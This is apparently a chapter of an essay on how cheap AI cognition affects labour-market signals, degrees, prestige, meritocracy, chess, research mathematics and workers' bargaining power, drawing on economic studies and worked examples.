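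A government could reserve such jobs by law. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, wages keep growing instead of collapsing if a planner slows automation from year 14 onwards. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all it could have produced. At that point, society would lose much less by letting the machines work and sharing out what they produce, provided that their owners agreed or voters could make them.

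## Degrees, essays and applications as evidence of ability

In most of the models in the previous section, employers know what each worker can do. In practice, they have to guess from degrees, application letters and samples of work. A good letter informs its reader and shows that somebody took the trouble to write it well. An AI system can write an equally informative one, but its quality reveals little about the applicant. Cheap machine cognition can therefore hurt even people whose work no machine can do, because they lose a way to prove they can do it.

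### Spence's condition

Economists call a costly act or credential that shows a hidden ability a signal. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, gave the standard account of how signals work. As LSE's *Signaling and Screening* (2009) summarises it, the signal has to cost productive people less than it costs unproductive ones. It then separates the two groups if:

cost to an able person < extra pay for sending the signal < cost to a less able person

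Suppose an able programmer's work on a small job is worth $300 to an employer and a less able programmer's is worth $200. Writing a detailed application takes $40 worth of the able programmer's time. It takes $120 worth of the less able programmer's time, because they have to puzzle over the job description. If employers pay $300 to people who send detailed applications and $200 to everyone else, the able programmer gains $60 by writing one and the less able programmer would lose $20. Only able programmers therefore write detailed applications, so employers are right to treat these applications as evidence of ability.

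If an AI tool cuts the cost of a detailed application to $5 for everybody, both programmers send one, and employers can no longer tell them apart. If half of all applicants are able, competition sets everyone's pay at $250. After the cost of applying, the able programmer's income falls from $260 to $245, and the less able programmer's rises from $200 to $245. Neither can safely stop sending detailed applications, because employers may assume that anyone who sends a short one is less able.

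If the tool only halved the effort each programmer puts into an application, employers could restore the signal by asking for applications twice as long. But once an application takes everybody the same effort, no requirement, however demanding, can separate the stronger programmers from the weaker ones.

The two programmers together are $30 better off after the signal fails, because they spend less on applications. In a lecture on Spence's model, Autor (2016) makes the general point that people can profit from producing evidence that costs more than it is worth to society. But society loses when a signal fails if employers need the information, for example to avoid giving a difficult job to someone who will botch it.

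### Cover letters on a freelance platform

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines what happened to such a signal on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The study covers about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to 2024. In April 2023 the site gave some paying members a tool that wrote a proposal at the click of a button. Employers could not see who had used it.

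Galdin and Silbert measured effort as how long an applicant took to submit a proposal after first clicking on the job posting. They also had an AI model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely each one responded to the job. A proposal the worker had copied almost word for word from an earlier one got no points for tailoring.

| | January 2021 to November 2022 | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
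| Average time spent on an application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Link between score and finishing the job with a five-star rating | Positive | None detectable |

In the earlier period, applicants who spent more time wrote better-tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to do the job well. Among proposals written with the site's tool, those that took longer scored lower. In 2024, applicants who spent more time were still more likely to earn a five-star rating if hired, but employers could no longer recognise them by their writing.

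To estimate who gains and who loses, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then simulated hiring without any written signal. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Able workers did badly partly because they tended to need higher pay to take a job, and applicants could now compete only on price. Average pay fell by 5 percent. Employers were about as well off as before, because lower pay made up for hiring less able workers.

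The simulation probably overstates the damage, because employers in 2024 still placed some value on a tailored proposal and the simulated employers cannot look for new kinds of evidence. Galdin and Silbert inferred workers' ability from effort and prices rather than observing it directly, assuming that able people find it easier to put effort into an application.

### Other evidence on AI-written applications

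*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) measured tailoring differently and also found that it became a weaker signal. In the latest version, from November 2026, the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 percent after the tool arrived. It fell by 36 percent even for letters written without the tool, so people who did their own writing also benefited less from tailoring. The data come from the same platform, so this is not an independent replication.

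Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs employers filled, how many jobs freelancers completed or what they earned in the months after the tool arrived. The steady number of jobs filled is compatible with Galdin and Silbert's simulation, in which the share of jobs filled barely changes and the large effects are on who gets them. The stable pay is harder to reconcile with the simulation, in which pay falls by 5 percent. Employers gave 22 percent more weight to applicants' past reviews when deciding whom to contact, and may have avoided the worst outcome by doing so.

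AI does not always make applications less informative. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, ran experiments in which job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT. They describe a pitch this way:

quality of pitch = effort + expertise + help from AI + chance

If AI helps novices more than experts, the two groups' pitches become more alike and evaluators make more mistakes. Expertise is easier to see if AI helps experts much more. In the experiments overall, access to ChatGPT raised evaluators' errors by 4 to 9 percent. But among people from non-English-speaking countries, it helped experts more than novices and made evaluators more accurate, possibly because poor English had hidden what these experts knew.

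A better letter may also not improve an applicant's chances. In two field experiments, *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved weaker applicants' letters the most but didn't get them more interviews, because it improved standard passages that recruiters cared little about. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI valued good human-written letters more.

### Two views of a degree

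Employers may value a degree for the same reason as a tailored letter, though a degree takes years instead of minutes. One view is that universities teach useful skills, and graduates earn more because they have learned more. Another is that able and persistent people find it easier to finish a degree, and employers pay for the ability that finishing reveals. People who complete a degree tend to earn more than people who studied for as long without completing one. This is hard to explain by what graduates learned in their last few weeks, though people who drop out may also differ in ways that employers discover for themselves.

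Both views are probably partly right, and AI affects a degree's value differently under each.

| Why employers pay for a degree | If AI supplies the same knowledge at work | If AI does students' coursework |
|---|---|---|
| Skill acquired | What graduates learned is worth less | Graduates may learn less |
| Ability shown | The degree keeps its value if employers still want the underlying ability | Less able students can finish too, so the degree shows less |

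Most people now in work finished their education before ChatGPT existed, so AI-written coursework cannot explain much of the fall in the return to schooling in American pay records. If AI caused that fall, it more likely did so by providing the skills that graduates had learned. If AI also makes degrees a weaker signal of ability, the effect would appear later, as students who had AI throughout their courses enter the job market.

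The two views also imply different harms from cheating. One is that students who skip the learning lose a skill, and much of that loss falls on them. The other is that students who get a credential without the ability behind it make the credential less convincing for everyone else who holds it, including those who did the work. Universities therefore have reason to police AI use even if students would accept the risk to their own education.

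If a university keeps its examinations secure, its degrees could even become more valuable as evidence of ability. Employers who no longer trust letters and essays would have more reason to rely on a result that an applicant could not have got from a machine.

### Making evidence costly again

The most direct remedy is to watch people work without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) argues that tests which ban AI may restore a signal's value, both by sorting learners and by changing how they practise. A supervised written examination is cheap to run for a large class. An oral examination tests understanding more thoroughly, because the examiner can ask follow-up questions that are easy only for someone who understands the answer. But examining 400 students for fifteen minutes each would take 100 hours.

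Such tests measure what people can do without AI, though many of them will use it at work. An employer hiring someone to check AI output needs to know how good that person's unaided judgment is. The juniors in the patent-lawyer experiment seem not to have gained such judgment from using the drafting tool. For a job in which AI reliably does most of the work, banning it from the test could exclude people who would have done well.

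Employers can also pay applicants to do a sample of the job. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live conversations and tests for more valuable jobs, or hiring someone for the first 10 percent of a job before offering the rest. Trying out five people this way for a $200 job would cost $100, including $80 for duplicate work. Trials make more sense for long contracts, although people with full-time jobs may find it hard to take part.

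Employers may not have to test every applicant thoroughly. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) cites a model by Ashlagi and colleagues in which a fairly cheap intermediate assessment gives some applicants another chance to show their ability. It also warns that an employer's best screening rule can place a substantial burden on applicants even when their submissions no longer help the employer choose better.

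Academic conferences face the same problem with research papers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. Such a paper may contain a correct and valuable proof, but it no longer shows that its authors could explain the proof to an audience, and conferences exist partly for such explanations.

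For its 2027 meeting, STOC limited each author to five submissions, ended author anonymity and made the submitted papers public. Authors also have to record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining their work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let them use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author has to give the talk and appear on camera. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

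In early November 2026, STOC's public list showed 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in either of the previous two years. The organisers had guessed there would be 1,200 to 1,600. A cap of five papers per author does little to reduce the total if most authors submit only one or two. Reviewers may have fewer papers to consider, because the list predates the deadline for videos and STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn.

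In Spence's terms, the video is a signal that should take little effort from authors who understand their proof and much more from those who do not. It is a weaker test than an oral examination because nobody can interrupt with a question. A determined author could rehearse an AI-written script, although preparing a convincing half-hour talk might teach them a good deal about the proof.

### Who gains from reputation and connections

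New tests take time and money, so many employers will probably rely more on what they already know about an applicant, which helps people with a long record of good work. Galdin and Silbert estimate that before ChatGPT, employers valued a highly rated freelancer about $87 above one with no previous jobs on the platform, other things being equal. A newcomer could make up part of that difference with a well-tailored proposal. Cui and colleagues note that the shift from letters to past reviews may favour established workers over newcomers. Young people in occupations exposed to AI are already finding it harder to get the first job that would start their record.

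Conferences can put newcomers at a similar disadvantage. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, allows most authors 20 submissions for 2027 but only one for authors who have never published at a major conference in the field. Such a rule limits careless papers from unknown authors but also gives talented newcomers fewer chances. Showing authors' names to reviewers, as STOC does, could have a milder effect of the same kind if reviewers trust a surprising proof more readily when it comes from a famous department.

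Reviews and publications at least record something a person has done. A family friend's recommendation or the name of a selective university may reveal much less, but employers may still benefit from using it. Suppose 60 percent of 1,000 well-connected applicants are able, compared with 30 percent of 9,000 others. Employers with 1,000 jobs and no better evidence will hire the well-connected and get 600 able workers, instead of the 300 they could expect by choosing at random from the others. But there are 2,700 able people among the others, more than four times as many as among the well-connected, and none of them gets a job. The 400 well-connected people whom a reliable test would have screened out benefit most.

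Employers in this example are acting sensibly. Each would have to pay for a better test, but much of the benefit would go to the applicants who are now excluded. Public examinations and shared tests of skill could spread the cost. Without them, some of the experts whom AI helped most in Cowgill and colleagues' experiments could lose that gain, because employers who stop reading letters won't see the improvement.

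## Esteem and the idea of merit

Employers look for evidence of skill because they want work done. But people also admire skilled people they will never hire, and they ask for their opinions and follow their lead. Whether this esteem can outlast a skill's market value depends on why people give it.

### Why people defer to the skilled

Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, explain esteem for skill as something learners give in exchange for access to skilled people. People learn a great deal by copying, so anyone who could study the best hunter or healer had an advantage. These experts had little reason to put up with learners, so learners offered flattery, favours and respect in return for being allowed to stay close and watch. Henrich and Gil-White call this freely given deference prestige and distinguish it from dominance, which people get by force or threats.

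Skill can be hard to judge directly. Whether a hunter brings home large game on a given day depends partly on luck, so a newcomer would have to watch for a long time to find out who was good. It is quicker to see whom everyone else listens to. People therefore tend to defer to those who already receive deference, which adds to their prestige.

*Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) reviews the evidence for a link between prestige and skill. A study of more than 1,000 texts about leadership in 60 cultures found this link. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men with a high reputation as hunters shot more accurately, could pull a heavier bow and knew more animal calls, although their eyesight was no sharper. Much of the other evidence is weaker because researchers often recorded how skilled people were thought to be instead of testing their skill.

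A study of the Tsimane, in the Bolivian Amazon, comes closest to showing what happens when a skill loses its importance. In the village studied, hunting mattered less than it once had. Good hunters still received more respect than poor ones, but they had no more influence when a village meeting settled a dispute. Schooling and fluent Spanish did bring influence. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that respect for hunters was left over from older values, and predict that prestige brings influence only while people still value the skill behind it. The study covered one village at one time, so it cannot show how long that respect will last.

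### When a machine is the better teacher

If people defer to experts in exchange for the chance to learn from them, free access to a better teacher should reduce that deference. A trainee lawyer who can question an AI system at any hour has less reason to flatter a senior partner. Jiménez and Mesoudi also predict that people copy prestigious individuals more when skill varies widely within a group. AI can narrow such differences, as it did in the experiment by Cruces and colleagues. If people mostly see one another's AI-assisted work, the most skilled may therefore stand out less.

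The trainee still has reasons to please the partner, who can assign interesting cases and introduce clients. An AI system cannot do that unless the firm puts it in charge. Some deference would therefore shift from people with expertise to people whose position lets them control opportunities.

People also esteem others for reasons that have little to do with learning. Most of a singer's admirers don't hope to sing, and a firefighter's courage impresses people who will never enter a burning building. When researchers asked Tsimane villagers to name the important men in their village and say why, 72 percent of nominations went to men with formal positions and 2.5 percent were for knowledge. Jiménez and Mesoudi object that this question confuses power with prestige, but the answers still suggest that a formal position can bring a lot of standing. *Rethinking prestige bias* (Chellappoo, 2020)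 re-examines the idea that a tendency to copy prestigious people shapes human learning in general. The theory therefore explains the standing of teachers and advisers better than it explains esteem as a whole.

### What intelligence is supposed to deserve

Some people also defend high pay for intelligence on moral grounds. They argue that able, hard-working people produce more than others, that a competitive market pays people for what they produce, and that people deserve the value of what they produce. On this view, a surgeon's salary is a fair reward as well as a market price.

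The British sociologist Michael Young attacked this idea in *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958), a satire set in the 2030s. In Young's future Britain, merit means intelligence plus effort, tests measure it accurately, and able children from poor families rise to the top. People at the bottom can no longer tell themselves that they never had a chance. The word "meritocracy" is now a compliment, but Young's book introduced it as a name for a dystopia, as *In Defense of Merit to Overcome Merit* notes.

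The philosopher Michael Sandel argues in *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020) that nobody earns their inborn talents or the luck of living in a society that prizes them. In his example, the basketball player LeBron James would have been less fortunate in Renaissance Florence, where fresco painters were in demand. Sandel thinks that people who forget this luck become arrogant when they succeed, and that those who fail feel humiliated. *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy* describes the same pattern, in which the successful feel they deserve their rewards and those who rank low have only themselves to blame.

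People may still deserve rewards that depend on this kind of luck. A sprinter can deserve a medal even though many societies have never held a race, because desert may depend only on how people perform in the contest that exists. High pay can also be defended without appealing to desert, because it attracts able people to work that others need.

With AI, these two defences could support different conclusions. Suppose a machine drafts contracts for a few cents. High pay for drafting them would no longer attract people to useful work, so on the second defence it should end. But the lawyers who used to draft them would be as able and hard-working as before, so anyone who thought their ability and effort deserved the old salary would have no obvious reason to think they deserve less now. Their pay would fall anyway, and they would have to conclude either that pay had never measured their merit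 or that they had lost some of it.

### Who would gain if intelligence stopped paying

Bruenig (2026), in *Three More Thoughts on AI*, welcomes the prospect of intelligence losing its economic value. Strength once made people productive, but industrial machines reduced its value and intelligence took its place. Bruenig argues that people then read great moral meaning into what was only a feature of the technology of the time. If intelligence became worth as little economically as the ability to multiply four-digit numbers in one's head, few people could go on believing that being clever entitled them to twenty times someone else's income. Bruenig admits that society might find another basis for inequality.

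Bruenig's hope has some historical support, since women's pay rose relative to men's as physical strength lost its value. But the falling value of arithmetic skill mainly benefited the people who planned the calculations, which supports the worry.

Cheaper cognition might also widen the range of abilities that people respect. National Review says that Sandel, David Goodhart in *Head Hand Heart* and Fredrik DeBoer in *The Cult of Smart* all feared that automation would give people with high IQs an enormous and unjust advantage. That advantage looks less certain now that automation has reached cognitive work. Goodhart wanted manual and caring work to get more of the respect that now goes to academic ability, and cheaper analysis could help.

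However, respect does not always lead to higher pay. In spring 2020, people in Britain stood outside their homes every week to applaud health and care workers. A year later, the government proposed a 1 percent pay rise for nurses in England, which it eventually increased to 3 percent.

The economist Glenn Loury (2026) expects intelligence to gain value before it loses any. He compares AI with eyeglasses, which made poor eyesight irrelevant to most jobs without giving anybody perfect vision. Discipline, judgment and social skill would count for more if AI did the same for thinking. But Loury thinks that for some years AI will mostly complement highly able people, much as recording let a slightly better singer reach millions more listeners than the next best. Children from stable, well-off homes would have the best chance of learning when to trust AI and when to question it.

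Some experimental evidence supports both halves of this forecast. AI helped less educated people most on a general business problem, much as glasses most help people with poor eyesight. Among the patent lawyers, only the senior ones seemed to gain lasting skill from using it.

In *The New Cognitive Aristocracy*, Cyril Hédoin goes further than Loury and suggests that most people may gradually lose the ability to read and think well while a minority gets better at both. Bruenig, too, expects curious people to use AI as a tutor and others to use it to avoid learning, and admits to having done both. Unaided thinking would then become rarer, and perhaps more admired, even if nobody paid for it. But rarity alone is not enough to make a skill admired. Few people today can do long division quickly in their heads, and doing so earns them little more than mild surprise.

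### Talent as a way up for people without property

In *The End Of Upward Mobility*, Milanović and Gilman (2026) consider what people can do with high pay. They use the term homoploutia, from the Greek for "same" and "wealth", to mean being rich in both wages and property. In the United States, about 30 percent of people in the top tenth by income are also in the top tenth for both income from work and income from capital. These people make up 3 percent of the population, compared with less than 1 percent in Mexico, where well-paid doctors and lawyers seldom own enough to be among the richest capitalists.

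Milanović and Gilman argue that AI threatens this arrangement, most of all for people who have talent but no property. Suppose a doctor from a poor family saves $50,000 a year for 20 years and earns 4 percent a year on it after inflation. The doctor ends up with about $1.5 million, which yields $60,000 a year. If AI cuts the doctor's pay until it covers only living costs, the doctor can save nothing, while someone who inherited $1.5 million still receives $60,000 a year.

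The route was already narrower than this example suggests. In a passage quoted in *Milanovic, Homoploutia and Credentialism*, Milanović describes rich families buying expensive schooling and then turning it back into money, so that degrees conceal an advantage of birth. If much of the elite's talent is purchased schooling, a fall in the price of that talent would take away one of the ways rich families keep their children at the top. But these families would still have their property, while a clever child without any would have lost the best chance of acquiring it. Bruenig's hope for more equality therefore depends on who owns the machines and whether governments share out the income.

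### Chess after 1997

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. In 2006, Deep Fritz, a program running on an ordinary desktop computer, beat Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 to 2. Free phone apps now play far better than any person.

Chess nonetheless became more popular. The website Chess.com, which opened in 2007, had 100 million registered accounts by the end of 2022, although many belong to people who seldom play. The largest surge came in 2020, when people were confined to their homes and Netflix released a drama about a chess prodigy. The strength of chess machines did not prevent this surge, which had other causes.

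Computers have made chess easier to watch. Broadcasts now display a computer's assessment of each position, so even a beginner can see when a grandmaster has blundered. In Henrich and Gil-White's terms, the grandmaster has become less important as a teacher, because learners can get the best move from a program. Fans still admire the grandmaster as a performer. Far fewer people watch the championships that programs play against one another, although the games are stronger.

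Incomes at the very top have been less impressive. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in the 1990 world championship. In 2024, Gukesh Dommaraju and Ding Liren played for $2.5 million, about a third as much after inflation. Deep Blue doesn't explain the drop well, because the prize fund had already fallen to $1.5 million for Kasparov's 1995 title match. Sponsors' interest had depended on politics and personalities, including the Cold War rivalry that made chess front-page news in 1972.

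New income in chess has come mostly from entertaining and teaching people online. Levy Rozman became the most popular chess presenter on YouTube as an International Master, the title below grandmaster. Many stronger players earn much less. The market now rewards people for explaining chess well or being fun to watch, as well as for playing well.

Cheap machine skill has also damaged trust in evidence of human skill, much as it did for cover letters. People need some assurance that a human performed the feat they are admiring. A strong online game may be the work of a program, and organisers of major tournaments scan players for hidden devices.

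### Mathematicians in 2026

Unlike chess players, mathematicians produce something other people use. A theorem is equally true and useful whether a person or a machine proved it. Research mathematicians therefore had both kinds of standing, as performers of difficult feats and as suppliers of results nobody else could provide.

In 2026 mathematicians lost much of the second kind. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that human mathematicians were "forevermore dethroned" as the planet's main provers of theorems. Two days after the announcement, Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI company, angered an audience of about 150 at Berkeley by warning them that their profession might not exist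 by the time they graduated.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. About a month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove it together around 2050. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the work took about six weeks and produced some 17 million lines of computer-checked proof, which people had not yet had time to understand. At almost the same time, an Italian mathematician who had worked on the problem alone for nearly 12 years rushed out an unfinished manuscript.

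### The medallists' defence of understanding

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems in many fields, but argued that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of progress towards that goal because it almost always required new ideas, which mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. The medallists feared that a flood of hurried machine solutions would disrupt this process and leave earlier authors without credit.

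*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that more than 7,000 people had signed the statement within a week. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers did not sign and published his reasons. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that mathematicians had changed their idea of understanding before, for example when they accepted proofs that no individual could fully absorb. András Juhász, an Oxford professor, writes in *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that many mathematicians, himself included, fear for their jobs, and that recent statements often confuse this fear with the purpose of mathematics.

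The medallists' view of what matters in mathematics is older than the threat from AI. William Thurston, also a Fields medallist, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the point of a proof is to help people understand mathematics. That is a reason to be less suspicious when experts say that the part of their work a machine has learned was never the important part, although people said much the same about arithmetic. The harder problem for the medallists is that funders and hiring committees have long judged mathematicians by their theorems, and understanding is much more difficult to count. An AI system that explained new proofs well could also compete with mathematicians as interpreters.

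### Who gets the credit

If a mathematician publishes a theorem that an AI system proved, it isn't clear what the mathematician should get credit for. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes giving no credit for any part of a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Credit would go to what remained, such as choosing the problem or inventing a concept. This would make scarcity an explicit condition of merit. A lemma that took somebody a year would earn no credit once a standard tool could prove it, and the credit for a given paper would shrink as the tools improved.

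Giovanni Mongardi, in a comment quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), doubts that anyone can claim authorship once AI proves the results. Everyone condemns buying a finished paper, studying it and publishing it under one's own name, but some accept putting a known question to an AI system, studying its answer and publishing that. Mongardi thinks nobody could tell the two apart.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, called for action on the challenges AI poses to research. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that the declaration's signatories would reserve credit for humans, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author and OpenAI signs papers as a company. Honest disclosure would help readers decide for themselves who deserves credit. In *On AI statements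 in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) reviewed how authors reported their use of AI in a week of new papers in two fields, and set out to remind some of them of their responsibility to disclose it.

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want mathematicians to base esteem less on who proved something first and more on judgment, explanation and looking after a shared body of knowledge. Departments would then rely less on papers and more on talks, oral examinations and mentoring, a change in the same direction as STOC's video rule. This could preserve esteem within the profession, where colleagues can recognise a deep question or a clear explanation. Outsiders mostly heard about mathematicians who solved famous problems, so they may find it harder to see what there is to admire.

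### The youngest mathematicians

The change can be pleasant for people who are already established. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), Matt Baker, whose reputation does not depend on his next theorem, calls AI "a fantastic tool" at this stage of his career. He uses it for everything from proving theorems to proofreading exams.

The prospects look worse to mathematicians who have not yet established a reputation. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff report on 268 graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions. According to DeepTech, nearly 70 percent had become less inclined to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three quarters had lost some motivation for research. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3 percent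 expected it to become harder to get an academic post.

More than half of those who used AI in their research said they did not like it. More than 60 percent still paid for a subscription themselves, and about 17 percent of all respondents spent $200 a month. DeepTech attributes much of this spending to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. If so, many are paying for a tool they dislike mainly because their rivals have it, and few of them are better placed in the job market as a result.

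The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and then spread, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. It also doesn't distinguish fear of unemployment from loss of pride in the work. But respondents answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and most still had their jobs when they reported changes in motivation, so morale can evidently fall well before employment does.

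### Skilled work and self-respect

Most research on work and self-respect concerns people who lost their jobs altogether. In *Unemployment impairs mental health* (2009), Paul and Moser combined hundreds of studies and found that 34 percent of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16 percent of employed people. Studies that followed the same people over time indicated that losing a job was part of the cause.

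Some of the damage comes from failing to meet others' expectations. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) used German survey data to follow unemployed people as they reached retirement. Their days and incomes changed little, but their life satisfaction rose considerably once they could call themselves retired. People who retired from a job showed no comparable rise. This suggests that cheap machine cognition would hurt people less if society stopped expecting them to earn a living by their skill.

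Sharing the misfortune with one's neighbours is not enough, though. In *Marienthal* (1933), Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel studied an Austrian village where the textile mill had closed and about three quarters of families had nobody in work. People had far more free time than before but borrowed about half as many library books, and the men often could not say how they had spent the day. The families were also very poor, so the study cannot show how they would have lived on a good income.

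None of this research separates the effects of losing skilled work from the effects of losing any work. The handloom weavers are a closer case because many valued their independence enough to keep weaving for less than a factory paid. The survey of mathematicians is closer still, but it covers only a few months and a profession whose members chose it largely for love of the subject. An accountant who never enjoyed bookkeeping may be mostly relieved to lose it.

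### How many people admiration can support

People will probably keep admiring human achievement, as they have in chess, but admiration can provide a living for only a few people, as it does in sport. If mathematicians had to live on admirers' money, a handful of gifted explainers might do well and most university mathematics departments would close. But universities also pay mathematicians to teach, which gives them an income that chess players lack. That income depends on students continuing to want human teachers.

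Esteem that brings no income can reach many more people. If a million amateurs belong to chess clubs of 50, there are 20,000 club champions, and each has the respect of 49 people who know how hard the game is. How well machines play doesn't affect the rankings within a club. Choirs, sports teams and congregations work similarly. But this respect stays within the group, and like the respect given to Tsimane hunters, it may bring no influence over anything else.

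Other advantages will still determine who gets the best houses and whose opinions count in public. Looks already affect pay. *Beauty and the Labor Market* (Hamermesh and Biddle, 1994) found that plain people earned 5 to 10 percent less than people of average looks. If intelligence stopped raising pay, looks would explain a larger share of the remaining pay differences, even if that penalty never grew. Family connections already matter more when employers stop trusting applications.

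Wealth is the strongest candidate to replace cognitive skill as a source of status, because it buys whatever stays scarce after thinking has become cheap, including land and other people's time. People may defer to a rich person because they hope for a favour or fear losing a home or a grant, which is closer to what Henrich and Gil-White call dominance than to prestige. A clever person without property could then still be admired but have very little power to refuse a rich person's demands.

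## Bargaining power at work

Workers have bargaining power, the ability to win better terms from an employer, when they have somewhere else to go and the employer would be worse off if they refused its offer. This power affects pay even when nobody strikes or resigns, because both sides know what they would lose if they failed to agree.

### The threat of replacement

A standard model of pay negotiations starts from each side's outside option, meaning what it gets if they reach no agreement:

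pay = w₀ + β(y − w₀ − v)

Here y is the value of what the worker produces, w₀ is what the worker could earn elsewhere, and v is the profit the employer could make from the job without the worker. The part in brackets is what the two sides gain by agreeing, and β is the worker's share of that gain.

Suppose a claims analyst produces work worth $100,000 a year and could earn $60,000 elsewhere. The employer would make nothing if the job stayed empty. The two sides split the $40,000 gain equally, so the analyst earns $80,000. Now suppose a machine can do the same work.

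| Yearly cost of the machine | Employer's profit with the machine | Analyst's pay | Employer's profit with the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine exists | – | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| $90,000 | $10,000 | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| $70,000 | $30,000 | $65,000 | $35,000 |
| $60,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |

In every row the employer does at least as well by keeping the analyst, so it has no reason to install the machine. But the analyst's pay still falls, by $5,000 even when the machine costs $90,000, which is more than the analyst was earning. Pay also no longer depends on the value of the work. It is now halfway between the machine's cost and what the analyst could earn elsewhere. If other employers can use the machine too, the analyst's earnings elsewhere would also fall. If they dropped to $50,000, the $70,000 machine would bring the analyst's pay down to $60,000.

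Some bargaining theorists object that an employer's threat is not credible if carrying it out would leave the employer worse off than the existing deal. On their account, pay would stay at $80,000 until the machine cost less than that, and would then fall to match the machine's cost. The $70,000 machine would still cut the analyst's pay even though nobody buys it, but to $70,000 instead of $65,000.

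There is some evidence that the threat of automation weakens workers' bargaining power. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, compared American wages with an index of how easily machines could do each job. The threat of automation lowered pay, especially where unions were stronger, and reduced the extra pay that came with experience. The effect may have been larger with strong unions because their members had more to lose. In Germany, Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, found that exposure to robots increased manufacturers' power over routine workers in parts of the former East where unions were weaker, which suggests that unions also help workers keep their bargaining power.

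Leduc and Liu (2024) argue that the threat of automation is strongest in economic booms, when a shortage of workers would otherwise push up pay. An earlier version of their paper, *Robots or Workers?*, uses this to explain why American wages grew slowly after the 2008 financial crisis even when unemployment was very low. In their model, the option to automate has one benefit for jobseekers, because it makes vacancies more valuable to employers and so encourages them to create more.

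### Where workers' power comes from

A scarce skill gives workers power because they are hard to replace. But people with ordinary skills can also have power if they work where a stoppage is expensive. Thousands of people could learn to operate a dockside crane, yet one operator who walks off mid-shift can delay a ship.

Workers gain bargaining power by organising because a firm loses more per worker when they all leave together than when one leaves alone. In *There is power in general equilibrium* (2023), a firm whose collective pay talks fail has to replace its entire workforce. Suppose a warehouse employs 50 packers. If one leaves, the others cover most of the work, and the firm loses $200 a week until it finds a replacement. If all 50 leave together, orders stop and the firm loses $100,000 a week, or $2,000 per packer.

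Cheap machine cognition removes the bargaining power that comes from scarce mental skill. It also weakens people in mental work whose power comes from their position, because an employer that already uses an AI system for some of the work can expand the system's share more quickly than it could recruit and train strikebreakers. A crane operator keeps that positional power until machines can run the crane.

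AI doesn't prevent workers from organising, but a strike does the employer little harm if machines carry on with the work. A union could recruit every translator in a country and still have no leverage over clients who are satisfied with machine translation.

### Machines aimed at well-paid jobs

Bargaining power can also give employers a reason to automate. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) study jobs in which a union contract, a licence, bargaining or custom raises pay above what the same worker could earn elsewhere. They call the extra pay a rent. Their definition excludes extra pay for specialised skills, so it differs from a scarcity rent.

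Suppose two clerical jobs need the same ability, and the people in them could earn $20 an hour elsewhere. One job pays $20, and the other pays $27 under a union contract. If a machine can do an hour's work in either job for $24, the employer automates only the job that pays $27. The employer saves $3 an hour, but the clerk moves to a $20 job and loses $7, so together they are $4 an hour worse off.

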